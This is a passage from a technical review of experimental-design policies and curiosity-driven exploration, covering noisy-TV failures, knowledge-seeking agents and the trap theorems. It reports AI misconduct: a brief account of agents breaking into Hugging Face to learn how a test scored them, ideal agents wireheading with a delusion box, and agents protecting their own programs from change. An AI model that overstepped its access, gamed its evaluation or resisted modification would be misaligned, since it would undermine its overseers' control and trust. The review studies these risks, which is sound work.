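Neither robust objective would help the experimenter with the two instruments. In the game, nature needs a budget of 0.74 bits to turn an instrument with a 10% error rate into a coin toss, but only 0.32 bits to do the same to the crude one. The broken instrument, whose assumed error rate is 10%, therefore counts as the safer choice. It also scores higher for the first question under the Gibbs objective with the likelihood raised to a power. Both methods reduce trust in all the data by one general rule, but the problem here is that data from one of the instruments should not be trusted at all. Discounting outliers would not help either, since a "yes" from a broken instrument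 looks like any other "yes".

### Retraining the policy partway through

Step-DAD addresses the other weakness of a trained policy, its lack of practice with the history that actually occurs. Because the gains of successive experiments add up, total EIG splits into two parts after any number of experiments τ:

$$\mathcal{I}_T(\pi) = \mathcal{I}_\tau(\pi) + \mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi, h_\tau)\big]$$

Here R(π, h_τ) is the EIG of the remaining experiments given the history so far, and the average is over the histories that the policy produces.

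Once the first τ results are in, the policy only has to do well from that point on, given those results, rather than on average over all the histories that might have happened. The program pauses to fit a posterior to the real results, then resumes training from the existing weights on simulated continuations of the experiment, with that posterior in place of the prior. The objective is still sPCE, but only for the remaining experiments. Unlike the conventional loop, the policy still plans ahead. The program can repeat the update as often as time allows.

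Hedman and colleagues compared this with DAD on three familiar problems. The figures are lower and upper bounds on total EIG, in nats.

| Problem | DAD | Step-DAD | When it updates | Training steps: original, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, 10 measurements | 7.04–7.09 | 7.76–7.77 | after 6 | 50,000, then 2,500 |
| Money now or later, 20 questions | 4.78–4.81 | 6.71–6.72 | after 10 | 100,000, then 1,000 |
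| Comparing baskets, 10 questions | 10.18–11.48 | 13.88–14.62 | after 5 | 50,000, then 10,000 |

The gain in the money problem is large given that it took 1% more training. In the basket problem, Step-DAD clearly beats DAD, but its lead over a conventional one-step method is uncertain because that method scored 13.33 with a standard error of almost one nat. Each Step-DAD figure comes from only 16 histories, because every history needs its own round of training.

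Updating just past the middle works best. In the source search, an update after the first measurement raised the lower bound only to 7.05 because there was little data to learn from, while an update after the eighth raised it to 7.88. The update can also replace some of the original training. A network trained for 10,000 steps and updated after the fourth measurement or later did at least as well as a network trained for 50,000 steps with no update.

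These gains require computing time during the experiment. In the source search, about a minute of computing brought a substantial improvement, and longer updates had diminishing returns. A minute's pause would be awkward halfway through a questionnaire, and it would have to be repeated for each new participant.

Hedman and colleagues also drew the real source from a different prior than the one used in training. As the two priors moved apart, DAD's information gain fell to almost zero, while Step-DAD's stayed positive. However, only the prior was wrong in this test, and the likelihood was still correct. Some value of θ matched the real process, so the model was not misspecified in the strict sense, and they say that their method does not tackle misspecification directly. They also calculated the scores under the new prior, as if the analyst knew about the change. With the broken instrument,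 Step-DAD's update would fit a posterior to coin tosses, concentrate it on half the boxes, and train the policy to search there.

### Putting the fault into the model

Another approach is to make the model broad enough to include the fault. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* cites work that adds flexible components, such as Gaussian processes, which can represent curves of many shapes. In the broken-instrument example, the model needs only one extra unknown, which is whether the instrument is broken. If the experimenter assigns probability b to that, her probability of getting a wrong answer from it is 0.1 + 0.4b. When b is above 1/4, this exceeds the crude instrument's 20% error rate, so the crude instrument has the higher EIG for the first question.

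The results can now also be evidence that the instrument is broken. If she starts with a 1% suspicion that it is, and ten answers to the same question split five to five, Bayes' rule raises her suspicion to 63%. If she can also test the instrument on a box whose contents she knows, training on total EIG favors policies that do this first, as it did with the sensor that might be wired backwards. This works only if she thought of the fault beforehand and gave it some probability, because no sequence of answers can raise b if it starts at zero.

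## Information gain, surprise and the noisy-TV failure

Even with a correct model, a policy can waste its experiments if its reward counts surprise as learning. Reinforcement learning researchers often give agents a *curiosity reward*, which each agent computes from its own experience, so that they explore when a task rarely or never gives reward. *Learning What Matters* (2026), a paper on robot exploration, distinguishes methods that reduce uncertainty from curiosity bonuses for experience that is new or hard to predict. All of these are sometimes called curiosity, though they can favour opposite experiments.

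### Four rewards and two coins

*Prediction error* is large when an outcome differs from what the agent's model predicted. A common form is the surprisal, −log p(y|h,ξ). *Novelty* is large when the agent has seldom met a situation before, and a simple version gives a reward of 1/√n for the n-th encounter. *Learning progress* is the fall in prediction error as the model trains on new data. *Information gain* is how much beliefs about θ change, and EIG is its expected value. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) trace prediction error and learning progress to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, the second of which used improvement as the reward instead of error.

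Suppose a screen shows tosses of a coin that the agent knows to be fair. A second coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. The table gives the agent's average rewards when it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| Reward | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 bit on every toss | 1 bit, then 0.92, then 0.87, falling towards 0.72 |
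| Novelty | Fades once both faces are familiar | Fades in the same way |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0.08 bits from the first toss, 0.04 from the second |
| EIG | 0 | 0.28 bits, then 0.20, then 0.15, and 0.007 on the hundredth toss |

The first toss of the unknown coin has one bit of entropy, or average surprise. On average, 0.72 bits of that would remain even if the agent knew the bias, so the toss is expected to give 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After one head, the agent gives another head a probability of 2/3, and the entropy of the next toss falls to 0.92 bits. The part that would remain if the agent knew the bias is still 0.72 bits on average, so the expected information gain falls to 0.20 bits.

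From the second toss on, an agent that maximizes prediction error prefers the fair coin, because its outcomes never become easier to predict. An agent that maximizes EIG prefers the unknown coin, because it can learn nothing by tossing the fair one.

Novelty fades on both coins because each has only two faces, so it does not distinguish between them. But a screen that shows 200 tosses at once has 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures, so every picture is new. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) uses a stricter definition, under which an observation one step away from an earlier one is not novel, so a picture that appears at the press of a button gets no novelty reward.

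Learning progress and information gain are both zero for the fair coin, but they differ for the unknown coin. Learning progress can't exceed 0.28 bits in total, because the agent's predictions can't improve by more than that. Information gain has no such limit, because the estimate of the bias keeps getting more precise, though the total is still less than 3 bits after 100 tosses.

Learning progress is also easy to measure badly. Suppose a simple program gives heads a probability of 0.5 and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result. After a head, the prediction is 0.55, and the program's surprise at that same head falls from 1 bit to 0.86, but its average surprise at the next toss of a fair coin rises slightly. If progress were measured by the fall in surprise at the result just seen, the program would record progress on every toss.

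### The screen in the maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. Agents trained on prediction error alone scored higher than random play in at least 70% of the Atari games. But Burda and colleagues saw that randomness could make this reward fail. The effect had not appeared in their games, so they built an environment to produce it.

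They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a reward for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, which had been a thought experiment until then. In long runs, though, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

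The agents predicted features rather than raw pixels. In one version, a network had learned these features by working out which action the agent had just taken. Features learned this way should leave out noise that the agent can't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind. They offer less protection against this television, because the agent's own action changes the channel.

The cause is in the reward itself. If the model is right, the average surprisal of an outcome equals its entropy, which is the sum of EIG and noise:

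$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid \xi)\big] = H(y \mid \xi) = \mathrm{EIG}(\xi) + H(y \mid \theta, \xi)$$

Prediction error rewards the whole sum, so an agent with a perfect model will still seek out the noisiest thing in its environment. EIG rewards only the first part, which is zero for the television. Burda and colleagues add that prediction error fails in the same way when a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or a restricted view of the environment makes predictable events look random.

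If θ has a finite number of possible values, an agent rewarded with exact EIG can't collect reward indefinitely, because its total gain can't on average exceed the entropy of the prior. In the game with eight boxes, that entropy is three bits.

This argument holds only if θ stays fixed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rewards itself for information about the current state of the world. Each throw of a fair die then yields log 6 nats, or 2.58 bits, because the agent learns which face came up. The next throw creates a new unknown, so the agent could throw the die forever. Information gain defined this way is as open to noise as prediction error is.

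### Seeking entropy and seeking information

Theorists studied the problem in a more abstract setting before anyone tested it with a television in a maze. Their *knowledge-seeking agents* ignore outside rewards and consider a large class of possible worlds, such as every world that a computer program could simulate. Here θ identifies the true world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which maximize the entropy of what they will observe, from information-seeking agents, which maximize the expected divergence of their posterior over worlds from their prior.

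In a world without randomness, maximizing the entropy of outcomes is the same as maximizing EIG, because every outcome is certain once θ is known and H(y|θ,ξ) is therefore zero. The entropy-seeking agent that Laurent Orseau published in 2011 therefore works in deterministic worlds. In worlds with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", as Orseau said in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

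In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced entropy with information gain so that noise would no longer attract the agent. A random observation that is equally probable in every possible world doesn't change the posterior, so it has no value to the new agent. They prove that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. They also show that it avoids inescapable traps, which bears on whether curious agents protect themselves.

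The choice between the two utilities changes behaviour even in the box game. Suppose the experimenter can either ask whether the prize is in box 1 or watch a fair coin flip. The answer to the question has an entropy of 0.54 bits, all of which is information about the prize. The coin flip has a higher entropy, one bit, so a policy that maximises the entropy of the outcome watches the coin, even though the flip is pure noise.

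*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) tested information-seeking and entropy-seeking agents on a 10-by-10 grid. The information-seeking agent explored more effectively in random environments, while a source of noise could trap the entropy-seeking agents. Once the information-seeking agent had learned everything its model allowed, all actions had equal value to it, and it moved at random.

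These agents can calculate their posteriors exactly because the test worlds are tiny. The guarantee against noise belongs to that exact calculation.

### When an approximation mistakes noise for ignorance

Researchers divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. EIG uses the posterior to separate them. When an agent learns about its surroundings with a large neural network, θ is the network's weights, and nobody can compute the posterior over them exactly. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, note that the usual approximations require a lot of computation and are hard to extend to images.

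A substitute that takes less computation uses an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same data. The reward is how much their predictions of what will happen next differ. On pure noise, each network eventually learns to predict the average picture, so the predictions converge even though their error stays high. But until the networks have seen enough data, their predictions may differ as much for the television as for an unexplored room, and the agent can spend much of its early exploration on noise.

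Hou and colleagues propose *Learning Progress Monitoring* (LPM) as a way to filter out noise sooner. One network predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. A second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is the difference:

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

Here o_t is the current observation, a_t is the action, g is the older version's expected log error, and ε_t is the current version's actual log error on the new observation. On a noisy television, the two versions predict equally badly on average, so the reward averages about zero however large the error is. In a room that the agent is learning to predict, the current version does better and the reward is positive. Because neither version has trained on the observations used to measure its error, LPM avoids the false progress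 of the program that followed each coin toss.

Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain about the weights, and that it is zero when the information gain is zero. This lower bound does not guarantee that an action with a higher reward has a higher information gain, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of constant strength and that the updated model is scored on the data used to fit it, whereas the algorithm scores it on new observations.

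In the first test of LPM, one image was always followed by itself and another by a random image. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A method that estimates and subtracts the noise took about 400 steps, and favoured the image with the random successor until then.

They then measured exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one noisy version, a wall showed random pixels. In the other, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. LPM visited the most places in both, 1,434 and 1,340 respectively. Without noise, a method that rewards novelty visited 1,276 places and LPM visited about 1,269, calculated from its reported average over the three versions.

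Another test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of position and velocity into 100 regions and measured how many the agent visited. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and showed a random observation.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
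| Novelty relative to a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The last row shows the same failure that Burda and colleagues found. The ensemble also lost a third of its coverage, so disagreement is only a partial defence. LPM's advantage over the ensemble is less certain. LPM explored much less than the ensemble without noise, and its six-point lead with noise is smaller than the 14.6-point spread of its own five runs.

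### Tests from 2026

Bhaskara and Wang built a 30-by-30 grid to compare rewards that need only one model of the world. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured its model's error in predicting the fixed patterns.

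| Reward | Final error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the pattern | 6.84 |
| Novelty by counting visits | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

An untrained guess has an error of about 7.07, so the agent that maximized prediction error learned nothing about the fixed patterns. The rewards for pattern novelty and position novelty apply the same technique to different inputs, and of the two, only pattern novelty, whose input included the noisy pictures, failed. Learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to measuring improvement from a single observation, which is unreliable. Their method trains a second network to estimate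 the error that would remain after learning, averaged over many visits, and it performed nearly as well as the version given the true noise level.

The comparison leaves out ensembles and Bayesian methods, so it doesn't test EIG. The environment is also easy to explore by random movement, because no walls separate its two halves.

The 2026 test closest to the total EIG of a policy comes from Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*. Their objective is the information that a whole planned run would give about a model of the world. As in a sequence of experiments, it is a sum of gains in which each step counts only what the earlier steps have not already revealed. They approximate the posterior by an ensemble of five networks, and their reward is

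$$r_t = \log\big(K_t + s - R_t\big)$$

where K_t is the disagreement at step t, R_t is the part of it that earlier steps in the plan already account for, and s is an estimate of the noise. Without R_t, an agent could plan to visit the same uncertain corridor at every step and collect the full reward each time.

The approximation has an upper limit much like that of sPCE. Identifying which of five networks is right can yield at most log₂5, or about 2.3 bits, and one observation may provide all of it. Joseph and colleagues changed the formula to remove this limit, but the new formula no longer formally bounds the information gain. In a robot maze, exploration stalled early without this change. Their derivation also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, which is false in a room with a noisy screen.

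Joseph and colleagues tested the CIG reward on twelve tasks, five of which had noise that the agent's own actions triggered. In three noisy grid worlds, agents rewarded for prediction error, novelty or the entropy of visited states almost never completed the task, while agents using CIG or plain ensemble disagreement still succeeded. Joseph and colleagues describe both as immune to the noise by construction. Yet in the noisy version of the robot maze, agents using plain disagreement explored less than they had without noise, while agents using CIG kept nearly all of their coverage. Disagreement about noise vanishes only when the networks have learned enough to agree, so the immunity holds at the end of training but may not hold before then.

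An agent can avoid the noisy-TV failure even if its reward doesn't measure information gain. The agent in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) covered an entire 256 by 256 grid that contained a noisy region, using a reward based on learned representations of how situations are related in time.

### Noise in the training of design policies

The agents in these tests had to learn what was noise while they acted, whereas a design policy trains in simulation on a model that already specifies how outcomes depend on θ. If an experiment's outcome is a fair coin toss, its likelihood is 1/2 under the true θ and under every contrastive sample. This factor cancels in the stepwise sPCE reward, so the reward for that experiment is exactly zero in every run, with any number of contrastive samples.

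Methods that replace the likelihood with a trained network lose this exactness, but some still avoid rewarding noise on average. The InfoNCE score in iDAD and the reward for the probability the network assigns to the truth are both lower bounds on total EIG. A policy that only watches coin tosses has a total EIG of zero, so neither score can be positive on average, however poor the network is. The drop in the network's own entropy lacks this guarantee, so a policy could earn reward by watching the coin if the network is overconfident.

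The failure Burda and colleagues demonstrated is therefore not evidence against policies trained on EIG if the model describes the noise correctly. In the box game, the broken instrument is in effect a noisy television, but it is modelled as a working instrument, so EIG favours it.

A policy that is immune to noise can still pursue facts that nobody needs. Suppose a machine supplies an endless series of coins, each with its own unknown bias, and θ includes all of the biases. The first toss of a new coin always has an EIG of 0.28 bits and the second only 0.20, so a policy maximizing EIG would toss each coin once and move on to the next for as long as the machine ran. Every toss would provide real information about θ. If θ is only the position of the prize, the tosses have an EIG of zero, and the policy ignores the coins because a person left their biases out of θ.

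## How agents behave when information or novelty is their only reward

None of the curiosity rewards described above includes a term for survival or danger. Yet agents trained on them have learned to stay alive in video games, and one agent trained partly on novelty kept returning to objects that could kill it. These experiments bear only indirectly on design policies, because the agents are rewarded for surprise or novelty instead of information gain and can move around, unlike a policy that chooses survey questions. Theoretical results cover rewards closer to EIG, but only for idealized agents that nobody can build.

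### Avoiding death because it leads somewhere familiar

Burda and colleagues studied agents in 54 environments, rewarding them only for prediction error and never for the game's score. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the game's aim. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life was an event like any other, and the agent could keep earning reward in the next game.

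The agents learned to avoid dying anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that death returns an agent to the start of the game, which it has seen so often that it can predict what happens there. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the agent hits them, and losing all its lives restores the familiar wall. On this explanation, the agents avoided death only because it returned them to a familiar scene, and the same reward could have favoured dying if every new game had opened on an unfamiliar one.

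A familiar scene also yields little information, so a policy trained on total EIG would have a similar reason to avoid returning to one. But this matters only if some design can cause such a setback, and no question in a questionnaire can. The bioreactor described earlier is a better comparison, because its policy could starve the microbes. It stopped doing so with longer training, as one would expect if ruining the experiment reduces a policy's reward.

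Rewarding prediction error also produced behaviour that had nothing to do with survival. When one agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. The screen began cycling through random colours, and the controls stopped working. The agent probably broke the program by accident, since its play collapsed as well. In some other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored lower than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to high scores because designers build games so that progress brings new things to see.

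### Dancing with skulls

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, rewarded an agent for novelty. One neural network stays fixed at random settings, and a second learns to copy its output on the screens the agent sees. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which tends to be large for screens unlike earlier ones. The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose first level has 24 rooms, with keys, locked doors and many ways to die.

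Agents trained on novelty alone consistently found more than half of the rooms. They explored more when their expected reward continued past the end of a game than when it stopped there. Burda and colleagues had argued beforehand that an agent whose future reward drops to zero at "game over" may become too cautious. If the reward continues, an agent that fails a jump loses only the time it takes to replay familiar rooms. How much risk an agent takes therefore depends partly on how the programmer counts reward after a failure. A design policy trained on T experiments usually has the stronger reason for caution, because a design that ends the run early loses the information from the remaining experiments.

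The best-known behaviour in the paper comes from an agent that was also trained on the game's score. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous situations may stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In one recorded game, the novelty reward rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

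An agent trained on EIG might also approach the skull the first few times, because it could learn how the skull moved. Once it knew the rule, it would learn nothing from another jump, however rarely it had made that jump. The experiment is therefore evidence that a reward for rarity can draw an agent to danger, but it gives little reason to think that a policy trained on EIG would keep going back.

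The same agent was poor at saving resources for later. The first level has six locked doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The agent must open the two doors at the end to finish the level, so it has to leave two easier doors shut. It rarely did this, and Burda and colleagues conclude that the novelty reward gave it too little incentive to save the keys. Novelty did not produce the long-term preparation that total EIG would reward in principle, at least with the training methods of 2018.

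For comparison, another agent was rewarded for prediction error as well as the score, and it showed the noisy-TV failure in an ordinary game. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next.

### Over the wall

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* shows what a more recent novelty-like reward can produce. Its method, C-TeC, rewards an agent for being in situations from which its future is hard to predict. A neural network learns to match each state s and action a with a state s_f that came later in the same run, and the reward is high when the match is poor. With a perfect network, the expected reward would be

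$$\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s_f \mid s, a)\,\|\,p(s_f)\big)$$

The first distribution describes the states that follow this particular state and action, and the second describes later states in general. The reward is highest when the two are the same, which means that the current state and action give no information about later states. This objective is quite different from EIG, although people might call both curiosity.

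In one test, C-TeC controlled a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze by choosing the forces on its joints. It received no reward for reaching a goal, and it learned to leave the maze by jumping over the wall, which the reward did not penalize. None of the other exploration methods in the test discovered this. An EIG policy could learn a similar move if its simulator allowed it to jump and there was something to learn on the other side. Most existing design policies can't do this, because they choose only from a predefined list or range of designs.

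C-TeC also played Craftax-Classic, a game in which players gather food, build shelter, make tools and fight enemies using 17 possible actions. Without any reward for these achievements, it unlocked more of them than agents trained on prediction error, novelty or a bonus based on visit counts. The measure is the sum of success rates across achievements, so it does not show how long the agent survived or whether it took special care to survive.

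*Temporal Representations for Exploration* compares C-TeC with ETD (Jiang et al., 2025), which rewards an agent for being far in time from the states it has already visited in the current run. The two performed similarly when controlling a four-legged robot in a maze. C-TeC reached more states with the humanoid, though its results varied more, while ETD did better with a robot arm that had to move a cube. C-TeC did much better in Crafter, a survival game. An agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on its body and environment as well as its reward.

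In the noisy-screen test, C-TeC performed equally well with and without noise. This is because a random pattern drawn afresh at every step is equally unpredictable from every situation, so it contributes the same factor to both distributions in the formula, and the factor cancels. But unlike EIG when θ is fixed and has finitely many possible values, C-TeC's reward does not run out once the agent has explored everything. An agent trained on C-TeC's reward can keep moving between distant states long after it has stopped learning about them.

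### Agents that can choose what they see

A capable enough agent might interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. The box sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its real observations with whatever it chooses.

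Four ideal agents each begin with a prior over every world a computer program could simulate without randomness. They plan perfectly, which no real computer could do, and differ only in what they maximize and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it observes | Sets the observed reward to its maximum |
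| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | How much it has ruled out about which world it is in | Does not keep using it |

The reinforcement learner does not need to be certain that the box exists to use it. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it would expect without using the box, with rewards between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), assuming the best possible reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5.

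The knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the worlds consistent with its history h. In a world without randomness, this is closely related to information gain. If θ is the true world, observations simply eliminate some values of θ, and Bayes' rule divides the prior probability of each remaining value by ρ(h). The divergence of the posterior from the prior is therefore

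$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = -\log \rho(h)$$

In the box game, eliminating four of the eight boxes leaves ρ(h) = 1/2, a gain of one bit. The two utilities always rank histories the same way, but they can rank gambles differently because each additional bit of information raises −ρ(h) by less than the previous one.

False observations from a delusion box do not help a knowledge-seeking agent, because the agent wrote the program that produces them. The box's output would be the same in every world that contains one, so it can't help the agent distinguish those worlds, whereas observing the real world can. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true world when it chooses actions but still receives utility for ruling out the others. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. The argument shows only that the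 agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally.

A design policy with the right model would avoid false readings for the same reason. If the experimenter in the box game can make her instrument display "yes" whatever the truth is, that answer has probability 1 for every position of the prize. Its EIG is therefore zero, whereas a real answer about four boxes yields one bit. But if her model treats the fake "yes" as a genuine reading, EIG will count it as information. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* makes a similar point about agents that compute utility from a model of the world instead of directly from their observations. This protects them from rewarding themselves through false observations only if the model is accurate, and an inaccurate model can cause more urgent problems, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless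 one.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how an automated test scored the agents. OpenAI is not known to have trained these agents on expected information gain, so the case is evidence about agents that seek information to improve their score, rather than agents rewarded only for information.

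### Survival as a condition for learning

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the world read and rewrite their programs. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program.

With a delusion box, the ideal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like the survival agent, at least in the simple case analysed, where the only alternative program is a fixed one that makes the box output zero. The learner can give itself the maximum reward at every step as long as its own program remains in place, so it only has to protect that program. The prediction-seeker has a harder problem because it needs information about the world to avoid threats, but real observations cause prediction errors.

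The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, because a replacement program might stop choosing informative actions. But remaining intact forever without learning anything would give it low utility, even though this would satisfy the survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler agent that seeks surprises, and they call their results "statements" rather than theorems. The later knowledge-seeking agent for random worlds, described in the previous section, comes with a proof that it avoids inescapable traps.

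Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building a general artificial intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended, whereas the other agents they consider deceive themselves. Behaving as intended is a narrower standard than safety. They describe the agent as interested in every part of its environment, and nothing in its utility discourages it from taking apart something people value to learn how it works. A design policy is rewarded only for information about θ, which can be as narrow as the infection rate of one disease.

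### Why trying everything is dangerous

An agent has to know something about its environment to avoid traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show what can happen to an agent that must learn this for itself. They study agents that maximize an outside reward and are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, they eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this definition, since no other policy would do better from there.

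The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a sequence of actions that keeps reward close to the maximum forever. Given this, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

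The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent is optimal in every possible world, but tries some course of action only a limited number of times and then gives it up. Some other possible world matches the real one in everything the agent has seen, but one more try there would bring the maximum reward for ever. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it gives up in that one too and is not optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. An optimal agent must therefore try everything over and over, including actions that look pointless or dangerous.

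The second step adds up the risk. If destruction remains accessible, a situation keeps recurring in which some course of action destroys the agent with probability of at least ε. The agent takes that course infinitely often, and after n separate tries

$$P(\text{still intact}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a risk of 1% per try, the probability of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. (For agents that are optimal only on average over time, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version.)

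Two of the agents that the theorem covers use information gain to decide when to explore. One, BayesExp, starts exploring whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The other, Inq, comes from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which describes it as more inclined to take an expedition the more it expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues state that both agents try everything, even if the world contains a heaven. A prior with finite entropy limits how much there is to learn, so exploration becomes rarer, but it can still be fatal if it never stops.

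The danger comes from requiring good performance in every possible world, and an agent without that requirement may stop exploring in time. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an ideal Bayesian agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until an unknown date and 1 after that, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never explores again.

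The theorem therefore does not apply to ordinary EIG design policies, which run a limited number of experiments and are trained for average performance under one prior. Such a policy takes a risk if the information it expects to gain outweighs the information it might lose. Suppose the experimenter in the box game has one instrument that can test a single box, and another that can test any group of boxes but destroys all her equipment. With one test left, she should use the destructive instrument because it yields 1 bit instead of 0.54. With two tests left, she should first test a single box and then use the destructive instrument on about half of those that remain, which yields 1.41 bits in total, compared with 1 bit if she starts with the destructive test.

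The policy in this example protects the equipment while it is still useful for learning and wrecks it at the end, because total EIG includes no penalty for damage unless someone adds one. Even this temporary protection depends on the simulator. If the simulator left out that the second instrument is destructive, training would teach the policy to use it first.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that uses information gain differently. It never explores by itself, but is more likely to hand control to a mentor, who could be a human, when it expects to learn a lot. Mentee learns about both the world and the mentor's behavior. If it gives little weight to the very distant future, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

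Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and Inq. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. Mentee's safety during exploration depends entirely on the mentor, and it could still walk into a trap when pursuing reward on its own.

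## Whether maximizing information gain gives a policy goals and incentives

In the box game with the destructive instrument, a policy that maximizes total EIG preserves its equipment while it has tests left to run, then destroys it with the last test. The objective has no term for the equipment, so the policy preserves it only because it is useful for learning. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns behaviour of this kind. Whether this behaviour makes the policy an agent depends on the definition of an agent. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, has published definitions specific enough to apply to a design policy.

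### What counts as an agent

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats a system as agentic to the extent that it has affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some states of the environment to others and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred states. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Because agency depends on all three, limiting any one should reduce the danger.

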